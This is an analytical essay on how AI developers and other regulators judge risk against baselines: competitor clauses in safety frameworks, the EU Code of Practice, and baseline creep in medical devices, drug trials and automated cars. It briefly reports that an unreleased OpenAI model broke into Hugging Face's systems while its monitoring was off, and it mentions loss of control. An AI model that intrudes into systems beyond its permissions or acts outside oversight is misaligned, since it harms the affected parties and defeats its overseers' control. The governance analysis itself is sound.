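If each of ten successive models raises the chance of a successful attack by 10% compared with the one before, the chance ends up at 2.6 times its starting level. Each developer could still truthfully say that its own model added little. Wallace and colleagues raised this problem themselves and advised developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, so that small increases don't add up to a dangerous level unnoticed. Fifteen months after OpenAI released gpt-oss, Reflection AI used that model as one of the comparisons for judging Beam.

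Defenders of marginal risk can reply that withholding the tenth model wouldn't remove the other nine. If attackers can already download something just as good, withholding the new model denies the public its benefits without making anyone safer. This is a good argument when the models are interchangeable. It is weaker when the new one is cheaper to run or easier for a novice to use, because more people may attempt an attack even if the best attackers gain nothing.

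A limit on total risk addresses the objection better. OpenAI's "High" level serves as that limit in the gpt-oss study, much as minimum endogenous mortality can be used to reject a railway whose reference system was itself too dangerous. The limit must stay fixed when other developers release more dangerous models, or it becomes another comparison.

### Test scores are not harm

Developers want to know about harm, but they mostly measure capability. A simple way to connect the two is:

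expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

A biology test gives some evidence about the chance of success, usually for only one of the steps that an attack requires. The effect of an improvement in that step on the overall risk depends on whether the people it helps can also do the other steps. Suppose 10% of would-be attackers can plan an attack, 5% can do the laboratory work, and a model raises the first figure to 30%. If the two abilities are independent, the share who can do both triples from 0.5% to 1.5%, and so does the risk. If everyone who can do the laboratory work could already plan an attack, the share stays at 5% and the risk is unchanged.

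Developers can reply that they can't wait for attacks before they assess a model, and that a low enough score is informative, because a model that fails basic questions about viruses is unlikely to help anyone make one. However, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, points out that models now outperform experts on most of the biology tests that used to provide this reassurance. It recommends regular trials with human participants to check what the scores mean in practice.

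The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and AI companies launched four new leading models while it was running. METR says that nobody yet knows whether trials underestimate or overestimate AI's effect in the real world. They might underestimate it if participants use the models badly, for example. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often did better than novices with AI, so a determined user might get more out of a model than the average participant did.

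### Releases that nobody can undo

METR proposes running a trial about twice a year and relying on quicker tests in between. If a trial shows more uplift than expected, the developer of a closed model can strengthen its safeguards. METR limits the proposal to releases that are at least partly reversible, which excludes open-weight models. Developers of those models need stronger evidence before release, because they can't act on anything they learn afterwards.

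One more open-weight model changes little if its rivals are also open-weight, because they can't be withdrawn either. This is the usual reply, but it applies only when the baseline is as permanent as the new model. Suppose a developer justifies an open release by showing that its model is no more capable than a closed one. If the closed model's owner tightens its safeguards a month later, the baseline risk falls but the open model's risk doesn't. A release that added almost no risk on the first day could then become the easiest way to get dangerous help.

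## AI company policies that measure risk against competitors

AI companies also use competitors' models as a baseline when they decide how strong their own safeguards should be. These safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring of users, and protection against theft of the model. Several companies' safety frameworks, which are their policies for handling severe risks, let them weaken these safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. The argument is that an attacker whom one company turns away will use the competitor's model instead, so strict safeguards at one company hardly reduce the total risk.

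Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, examined clauses that measure risk against competitors for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit in London. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published a safety framework. At least six referred to competitors' models, openly or by implication: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Williams and colleagues think measuring marginal risk is sensible in general, but they find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor has caused more deaths.

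GAME would not allow this either. Under the French rule, nobody can justify opening a new metro by pointing to an existing one with poor safety, whereas these clauses let a company weaken its own safety because a competitor's is poor.

### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has had a competitor clause since April 2025. It applies when another developer has built or released a system with "High" or "Critical" capability, OpenAI's two levels of dangerous capability, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm this, and may then lower its own requirements only if:

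- it judges that the overall risk of severe harm won't meaningfully increase
- it publicly acknowledges the change
- its safeguards stay stronger than the other developer's, and it shares information to support this

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group assesses safeguards, and the company's leadership makes the final decision, so no outsider has to agree. The duty to publish adjustments is valuable because it lets the competitor dispute the comparison. But the group also considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient, so a careless competitor could influence an ordinary decision without OpenAI announcing an adjustment.

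The clause sets no fixed limit on risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European legal requirements, comes closer by ruling out deployment of a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable. The review *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises the use of words such as "acceptable" without measurable conditions, and warns that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

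OpenAI may soon change the clause, as it announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) gives two reasons: an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another model, Astra, seemed to be reaching the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI was still using the existing framework on 1 September, when it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first Critical model.

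### Anthropic's 2026 revision

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, allowed the company to weaken its safeguards in response to a competitor only in an extreme emergency and in consultation with governments. In October 2024, Anthropic added a broader clause under which it might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, or was about to. The rationale was that doing so would add only a small amount of risk. Anthropic would also have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

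This was still an exception to a firm promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk below acceptable levels. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time.

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said that such commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It said this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

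Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Its remaining commitments to delay depend on what competitors do:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads with a highly capable model | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
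| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | Delay as needed until its own measures reduce risk at least as much |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

"Highly capable" here means roughly that the model could replace Anthropic's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. A comparison with competitors can also strengthen safeguards, as it does in the last two commitments. But none of the three covers the situation that prompted the revision, in which several developers are equally advanced and one of them has weak safeguards. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it doesn't have to.

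If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must explain this in its regular public Risk Report. The explanation must cover how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it did to encourage regulation. Anthropic may redact sensitive details. The chief executive and another senior official normally approve the report. When the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors, must also approve it.

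These checks are stronger than OpenAI's, but they set no limit on total risk. The closest Anthropic comes to an absolute requirement is its plan to maintain or improve its existing protections against known chemical and biological weapons, whatever competitors do.

OpenAI and Anthropic use fixed baselines to define some danger levels. One of OpenAI's levels for biological and chemical threats compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline in its threshold for novel weapons. A competitor's release can't change these baselines, but it can change what the companies do once a model has crossed the threshold.

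### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

The other four companies used vaguer wording in the frameworks that Williams and colleagues examined in October 2025. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework allowed weaker security for a model if its capabilities didn't meaningfully differ from those of publicly available models with weaker security. The company had removed an earlier statement that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

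Under Meta's policy, a model reached the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Microsoft considered how much a model added beyond what existing tools, including open-weight models, already offered. Amazon referred to publicly available research and existing tools, which might include other companies' models.

In the passages that Williams and colleagues quote, none of the four companies names an outside judge, promises to announce a change or sets a limit that doesn't depend on other models. Google DeepMind's clause is the narrowest because it covers only security against theft, while Meta's affects whether the company treats a model as critically dangerous.

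### Judging a competitor's model

To use such a clause properly, a company has to establish that the competitor's model is dangerous enough, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would hardly change the total risk. Williams and colleagues point out that companies struggle to assess even their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't yet tell whether the model needed them. Constantin reports that OpenAI wasn't running its monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

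A competitor's safeguards are even harder to assess. Companies keep some of them secret, and different methods can achieve the same result. Published test scores may also be exaggerated or hard to compare. A company under commercial pressure has an incentive to overrate its own safeguards and underrate its competitors'.

### Two developers who cite each other

Suppose 100 people a year seek help with an attack, and two companies, A and B, offer equally capable models. Strong safeguards let 10 of them through, and weak ones let 60 through. We also assume that anyone who can get past one company's strong safeguards can get past the other's.

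| Safeguards | Attackers who get help if all 100 can switch models | If only 60 can switch |
|---|---|---|
| Both strong | 10 | 10 |
| A strong, B weak | 60 | 50 |
| Both weak | 60 | 60 |

If every attacker can switch between companies, A adds no risk by weakening its safeguards after B has done so. Once both are weak, each company can truthfully say that its own weak safeguards make no difference, although the two companies together let 50 more attackers through. By the same logic, neither has a reason to restore its safeguards alone.

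Meta's definition leads to the same result. If A's model and B's model are each enough for an attack, removing one would not prevent it, so neither is "critical". Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who develops cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough. Each mine's operator could argue that precautions at that mine alone would not have prevented the cancer, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all the operators liable.

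OpenAI's condition that its safeguards must stay stronger than the competitor's would prevent two companies from repeatedly lowering their safeguards in response to each other if both followed it and made no mistakes, because they can't both have the stronger safeguards. But small mistakes are enough to defeat it. Suppose companies A and B both have safeguards that deserve a score of 80 out of 100, but each underrates the other's by 10 points. A rates B's safeguards at 70 and lowers its own to 71. B then rates A's at 61 and lowers its own to 62, so A lowers its own again, to 53. Throughout, each company believes it is the more careful one. Publishing the evidence could stop the decline early if the competitor corrects the error.

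A third developer with no such rule could start the decline without anyone making a mistake. Williams and colleagues warn that one company that abandons safety norms could thus set the standard for the whole industry. They also share Wallace and colleagues' concern about small increases in risk that add up. Both problems need a joint solution, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes combining collective action among AI companies with government intervention. Until such a solution exists, a company could ask whether the total risk would be acceptable if every developer used the same argument.

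Williams and colleagues recommend against accepting these comparisons as best practice without much more analysis and public discussion. They leave specific remedies to later briefs. Their caution is justified, but a complete ban would go too far, because in some cases the added risk is close to zero.

### When the added risk is close to zero

The argument for measuring risk against competitors is clearest for theft. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, a thief gains little by stealing another, so expensive protection against theft prevents little harm. The same reasoning applies to misuse if attackers know about the downloadable model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from combining the two. Williams and colleagues doubt that these conditions usually hold.

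In the last column of the table, 40 people can't switch models, and 20 use only A while 20 use only B. When A weakens its safeguards after B does, 10 more attackers get help. If A is better known and 36 of the 40 use only A, 18 more get help. The models' average test scores can be identical in both cases.

Differences in access and reliability have a similar effect. An open-weight model that needs expensive hardware is a poor substitute for a free chatbot, and a model that gives a working answer one time in ten is less useful to a novice than one that does so nine times in ten. Two models may also have complementary strengths, so an attacker could achieve more with both than with either alone.

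For accidents, a competitor's failings are almost irrelevant. Suppose a chatbot with 10 million users gives seriously harmful health advice to 1 user in 100,000 each year, or 100 people. A larger company's chatbot has 500 million users and better safeguards, and it harms only 1 in a million, or 500 people. If the larger company lowers its safeguards to the smaller company's level, its chatbot will harm 5,000. The extra 4,500 people were not using the smaller company's chatbot, so its weaker safeguards had not put them at risk.

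The argument also fails for loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and nobody can stop it. Williams and colleagues consider a model with a 1% chance of causing loss of control. Adding a second model with the same chance roughly doubles the risk, and the two might make each other more dangerous if both escaped.

### Reference models in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, offers developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the Code, a company may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model for a particular risk. It can then skip some checks, such as independent external evaluation. METR's (2025) template for company safety frameworks includes a section on such models.

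The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's publication or have completed the Code's full risk process with an acceptable result. The company must also know enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards, and have no other reason to think its risk unacceptable. The new model must then meet three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
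- The new model scores no higher on relevant capability tests, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
- No known difference between the models is likely to increase the risk materially.

The company has to leave a safety margin for uncertainty. If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or carry out the checks it skipped.

| | EU rail rules | EU Code of Practice |
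|---|---|---|
| Why the reference counts as safe | Proven in use and would still qualify for approval | Already on the market before the Code, or passed its full risk process |
| What must be similar | Functions, interfaces, operating conditions and environment | Ways of causing harm, test scores, design and safeguards |
| If a difference could increase the risk | Prove equal safety another way, or add safety measures | Carry out the full checks |
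| Who checks the comparison | An assessment body | Mainly the company, which reports to the EU's AI Office |

The Code is stricter than the rail rules about differences between a new system and its reference, but its exception for older models is lenient. A model could qualify after a few weeks on the market, whereas a rail reference system needs a record of safe use. Test scores are also a weaker basis for comparison than years of service.

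A company must know the reference model well, which makes it hard to cite a competitor's closed model. The Code presumes that a company knows its own models this well, so those are the easiest to use. The reference's risk must also be acceptable, so a competitor's carelessness can't justify weaker safeguards, although it can under the companies' own clauses.

A separate provision does allow a comparison with competitors, exempting a model from the Code's security requirements if a more capable open-weight model is already available. Williams and colleagues consider it less clear whether companies may use competitors as a baseline for other safeguards. For A and B to cite each other under the rules on reference models, at least one would first need a model that had passed the full process or was on the market before the Code.

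## How the baseline drifts when each new system becomes the next reference

Under the EU's Code of Practice, an AI model that skips checks because it resembles a reference model apparently can't become a reference itself, since it hasn't completed the full risk process. Many other comparative rules have no such limit, so once a system has passed, the next developer can use it as the reference for a new one. If each system is slightly worse than the last, the accepted level of risk gradually rises, an effect called baseline creep.

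### Ten comparisons that all pass

Suppose each new system can be 5% more dangerous than the last without anyone detecting the difference or objecting to it. If R₀ is the original risk and m is the increase per generation, the risk after n generations is:

Rₙ = R₀ × (1 + m)ⁿ

With m = 0.05 and n = 10, this gives 1.63 × R₀. The tenth replacement is 63% more dangerous than the original, although every comparison passed.

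| Increase per generation | After 5 generations | After 10 generations | Generations until the risk has more than doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +10% | +22% | 36 |
| 5% | +28% | +63% | 15 |
| 10% | +61% | +159% | 8 |
| 20% | +149% | +519% | 4 |

These are worst cases, because they assume that every developer uses the whole allowance. But small steps are the hardest to detect. To have an 80% chance of noticing a 5% increase in crashes, a regulator who knows the old rate exactly must watch the new system until the old one would have had about 2,500 crashes. Checking the tenth replacement against the original takes far less data, because the increase is then 63% and a period in which the original would have had about 20 crashes is enough.

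### Margins, errors and changes of use

A tolerated margin, the amount by which a new system may be less safe than its reference, is the most visible cause of drift because someone has to write it down. Setting the margin at zero removes this cause, but then a system exactly as safe as its reference will almost always fail a strict statistical test.

Measurement error can also let worse systems through, though it doesn't cause creep by itself. Suppose a city's trams have 10 injury crashes over a certain distance, and the city approves any new model that has 10 or fewer over the same distance in trials. A model that is truly 20% worse has a 35% chance of passing by luck, and one that is 20% better has an 82% chance. The effect on the city depends on which models manufacturers propose:

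| Models proposed | Average risk of approved models, compared with the old trams |
|---|---|
| Half are 20% better, half are 20% worse | −8% |
| One in ten is 20% better, the rest are 20% worse | +12% |

The test is equally noisy in both rows, but risk rises only in the second, where something such as pressure to cut costs makes most new models worse.

Small differences in function or use can add up even when the rules allow no margin for a new system to be less safe than its reference. A shuttle that drives slowly around a business park might serve as the reference for a slightly faster one on a quiet street, which might then serve as the reference for an even faster one beside a school. Each shuttle looks similar to its reference, but the energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed, so ten speed increases of 5% raise it by 165%. A regulator who compares designs and conditions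 one step at a time, without counting crashes, could miss the total increase.

### Meshes, hips and surgical robots

American medical devices have some of the best-documented chains of comparison. Nearly all of them reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) process. According to *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States*, a manufacturer using this process shows that its device is at least as safe and effective as one already legally on sale, called the "predicate".

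*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (Zargar and Carr, 2018) traces the ancestry of 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. A typical mesh had 33 ancestors over about seven generations. Of the 400 earlier devices in the network, 97% descended from six meshes sold before 1976, when manufacturers didn't have to prove that a device was safe or effective. If each generation were allowed to be 5% riskier than the last, risk could rise by 41% over seven generations. The study counted links between devices, not complications, so it couldn't show whether risk had increased.

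The study did find that 12 of the 74 meshes with a traceable ancestry (16%) descended from at least one of three meshes that manufacturers had recalled for serious flaws in design or materials. The three had been on the market for three to five years before their recalls, so a two-year minimum like the one France sets for reference systems would not have excluded them on its own.

Artificial hips are even more closely linked. *The Interconnected Ancestral Network of Hip Arthroplasty Device Approval* covers 2,118 devices. Manufacturers recalled only 34 of them for design problems, yet 32 of the 51 hip devices approved in the year to May 2020 (63%) had at least one of those 34 among their direct or indirect predicates. Because these links are so common, a link to a recalled device is weak evidence that a particular new hip has inherited a flaw.

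One hip implant shows how a chain can fail. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the ASR XL, whose ball and socket were both metal, to 95 earlier devices. The implant combined three features that the FDA had accepted in separate devices, much as the invented metro combined one line's doors with another's brakes. Nobody ran a clinical trial of the three features together. The manufacturer later had to recall the implant because it shed particles.

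RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, quotes the three researchers as writing that the implant "was never shown to be safe and effective". Decades of comparing designs had missed the problem. An Australian registry revealed the implant's high rate of repeat operations after nine months by comparing its results in patients with those of all conventional total hip replacements.

Two large studies suggest that a bad predicate is a warning sign:

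- Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, examined the FDA's most serious category of recall, for devices likely to cause harm or death. Devices with a predicate in this category were 6.4 times as likely to end up in it themselves as matched controls were (95% interval 3.6 to 11.4).
- Everhart, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, analysed 35,176 devices and included less serious recalls. Citing three or more predicates with ongoing recalls went with a 9-point increase in the chance of a recall, compared with an average of 11.4%. Only 0.8% of devices did this.

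Neither result proves that flaws pass from one device to the next. Some kinds of device may be riskier, so that both the predicate and its descendant are recalled. Everhart and colleagues also found slightly fewer recalls among devices whose newest predicate was older, perhaps because the predicate's faults had had more time to appear. The French guides recommend recent references, which makes sense for keeping up with technology but leaves less time for faults to emerge.

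A long chain can also produce a good device. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (Lefkovich and Rothenberg, 2023) traces the da Vinci Si surgical robot to 50 devices in 15 regulatory categories, including a surgical sponge and an operating table. By the paper's account, da Vinci robots had been on sale for more than 15 years without a major recall, though the study did not try to establish whether the robot's ancestry had made it more dangerous. Lefkovich and Rothenberg use "predicate creep" to mean the accumulation of small changes in technology or use over repeated clearances. They argue that some creep is necessary for innovation, and propose requiring extra evidence, such as a small clinical trial, when a device differs sharply from its closest predicate.

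AI-based devices go through generations faster than meshes. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covers the 168 AI-based devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. Their predicates had a median age of 2.2 years, whereas the meshes' predicates were 4.5 years old on average. About 65% of the AI devices' predicates also used AI, and 97% had reached the market through a 510(k) comparison.

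It is less clear whether the other predicates are similar enough to the new devices. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) likewise found that more than a third of the AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021 had a device without AI as their immediate predicate. Almarie and colleagues found that only 29% of the public summaries gave both how often a device catches a disease and how often it correctly rules one out, so outsiders will struggle to tell whether accuracy is slipping from one generation to the next.

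### Biocreep in drug trials

Medical researchers call this "biocreep" when it happens in non-inferiority trials. *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes it as a process in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the control for the next generation of trials, and the benefit to patients shrinks over time.

According to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, margins are typically set to preserve at least half of the control's effect. If three successive drugs each preserved exactly half, the third would have an eighth of the original benefit. That is very unlikely in well-run trials, because a drug exactly at the margin has a 2.5% chance of passing, so three in a row would pass about once in 64,000 attempts. Drugs that are only slightly worse than their controls pass much more often, so a slow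 decline is more plausible than a rapid one.

Badly run trials make biocreep more likely. If some patients in each group end up taking the other group's treatment, the difference between the treatments is harder to see. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* models four consecutive trials in which the treatments are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original. When 10% of patients switch groups, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior treatment can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. The chance of four such mistakes in a row would then rise at least 100-fold, from about 1 in 2.6 million to between 1 in 24,000 and 1 in 10,000.

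The drift also depends on the size of the margin. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, found that comparisons of stents or valves from different manufacturers often allowed more than 1.5 times the control's risk. If each of three generations used up a margin of 1.5, the third would have about 3.4 times the original risk. Researchers normally justify a margin by some other advantage of the new treatment, such as fewer side effects, but in many of these trials the treatment had no clear advantage.

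### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

AI models can go through generations much faster than medical devices. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Chen and Alaga, 2025) examines what happens when developers move from a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, to a post-AI baseline that includes the riskiest models already available.

Suppose 5 out of 100 novices can complete a dangerous task without AI, each new model helps 2 more to succeed, and developers consider an increase of 5 or more unacceptable:

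| Model | Successes per 100 | Added, post-AI baseline | Added, pre-AI baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| Third | 11 | 2 | 6 |
| Sixth | 17 | 2 | 12 |

All six models pass against a post-AI baseline, but the third model fails against a pre-AI baseline. Chen and Alaga warn that a shift towards post-AI baselines can make each model look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

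Chen and Alaga reviewed developers' safety policies and found that the policies do not consistently specify which baseline they use. OpenAI's framework, for instance, uses the tools of 2021 as the baseline for one danger level and competitors' current models in another clause. Chen and Alaga ask developers to state their baseline, to be more open about the factors that affect risk, and to prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

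The problem had not gone away by April 2026, when *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still described developers' baselines as heterogeneous.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) adds that a baseline of current AI might include a company's own models or only its competitors'. If it includes the company's own, a single developer can go through every step in the table above on its own. The paper also recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. This slows creep but doesn't stop it, since ten increases that each equal 5% of the original risk still add up to 50%, compared with 63% when they compound.

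*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats open-weight models as the greatest concern. It argues that a developer must not justify an open-weight release by comparing it with the developer's previous one, since risk could then grow exponentially.

### The case for letting the baseline move

In *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks*, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, uses the term "risk creep" for small increases in risk that add up across many models. It accepts that one irresponsible developer could shift the baseline for everyone, but argues that a fixed standard could handicap developers whose competitors have weaker safeguards, and might be impossible to maintain without industry-wide rules.

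A post-AI baseline is also right when people can already download an equivalent model. In the novice example, a copy of the third model would appear to add 6 successes when measured against a pre-AI baseline, but withholding the copy would prevent none of them.

The Forum points out that the world also changes for reasons unrelated to AI. If a new vaccine halves the harm that a virus could do, a calculation based on the world of 2023 overstates the danger.

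A moving baseline can also preserve progress. If ten generations of trams each carry 5% less risk than the one before, the risk falls by 40%. A rule of "no worse than the last one" requires the next manufacturer to keep that reduction, while a rule of "no worse than the original" would let the risk return to its original level.

### When human drivers improve

An old baseline can be too lenient, as in road traffic. Cars gain automatic braking and other safety features, so an average human driver may crash less often in ten years without driving any better. Suppose human crash rates fall by 2% a year, and an automated car is 10% safer than the average driver of 2026. If the automated car's crash rate stays the same, human drivers will be safer than it after a little over five years. By 2036 it will be 10% more dangerous than they are, but its manufacturer could still use the 2026 figures to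 advertise it as 10% safer.

The baseline doesn't always become stricter over time. American road deaths per mile were higher in 2024 than in 2013, so a benchmark based on the 2013 rate would be about 9% stricter than one based on the 2024 rate. A regulator therefore has to measure the current rate instead of assuming that it has fallen.

Automated cars will also change the baseline. If they have a fifth of the human crash rate and do half the driving, the average for all traffic is 40% below the human rate. A new automated car could then have a crash rate 30% below the human rate and still make the roads more dangerous, if the driving it replaced had the average crash rate. Regulators will have to decide whether "average traffic" includes the automated cars they have already approved.

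### What each remedy costs

The effect of different rules is easiest to see with the same chain. The original system has a risk of 100, and each developer proposes a system 5% worse than the last approved one:

| Rule | Highest risk approved in ten generations | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with the previous system, with a 5% margin | 163 | Baseline creep |
| Compare with the original, with a 5% margin | 105 | The baseline ages, and old data may not be comparable |
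| First update the previous system for good practice, which cuts risk by 2% per generation | 133 | Somebody has to define good practice and estimate its effect |
| Absolute ceiling of 130 | 128 | Requires an estimate of total risk |
| Running total, with at most 20 added across all releases | 116 | Developers must share data and divide what remains |
| The reference must still pass today's rules | Depends on the rules | Somebody has to reassess the old system |

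A fixed historical baseline stops creep most directly. For migraine drugs, *A victim of its own progress* recommends basing margins partly on the original trials of the control drug against a placebo, to show how much of the original benefit remains. This works only if the results of those trials still hold for today's patients. For AI, researchers would have to keep recreating conditions without it, as the organisers of the virus laboratory trial did when they blocked even the AI summaries in search engines. That will become harder as people forget how they used to work without it.

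Researchers can avoid a chain of comparisons when all the options exist at the same time. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* tests several lengths of treatment in one trial, instead of shortening the treatment a little in each new trial. A developer can't test AI models that don't exist yet, but it can run its older models through the same current test as the new one.

The European rail rules require a reference that would still qualify for approval. This breaks the chain of comparisons only if approval depends on something other than another comparison. If today's rule is "no worse than the previous system", a reference that passed it once will pass it again. In the American device system, even a recall does not automatically disqualify a predicate. The French rules are more demanding because they require updating for good practice, but in the table this only slows the drift. To cancel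 a 5% margin, good practice would have to reduce risk by about 4.8% in every generation.

An absolute ceiling on risk stays the same however many generations of systems pass, though risk can still rise to that limit. A ceiling is especially hard to apply to AI because, as Williams and colleagues explain, there is little evidence for calculating the probability of a catastrophe.

The Frontier Model Forum also mentions that developers could commit to being at least as strict as the current industry baseline and share enough information to make the comparison possible. Sharing the information would help, but the industry baseline can deteriorate too, so the commitment wouldn't stop creep unless someone also fixed a minimum.

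For a single chain of replacements, a running total is equivalent to a fixed baseline with a wider margin. It is more useful when new systems join the old ones instead of replacing them, as AI models do when earlier models stay available. Someone then has to track the total across the industry and decide who may use what is left. If nine developers have already used 19 of the 20 points, the tenth could be refused permission for a model that adds 1.5, even though the others added more than 2 each on average.
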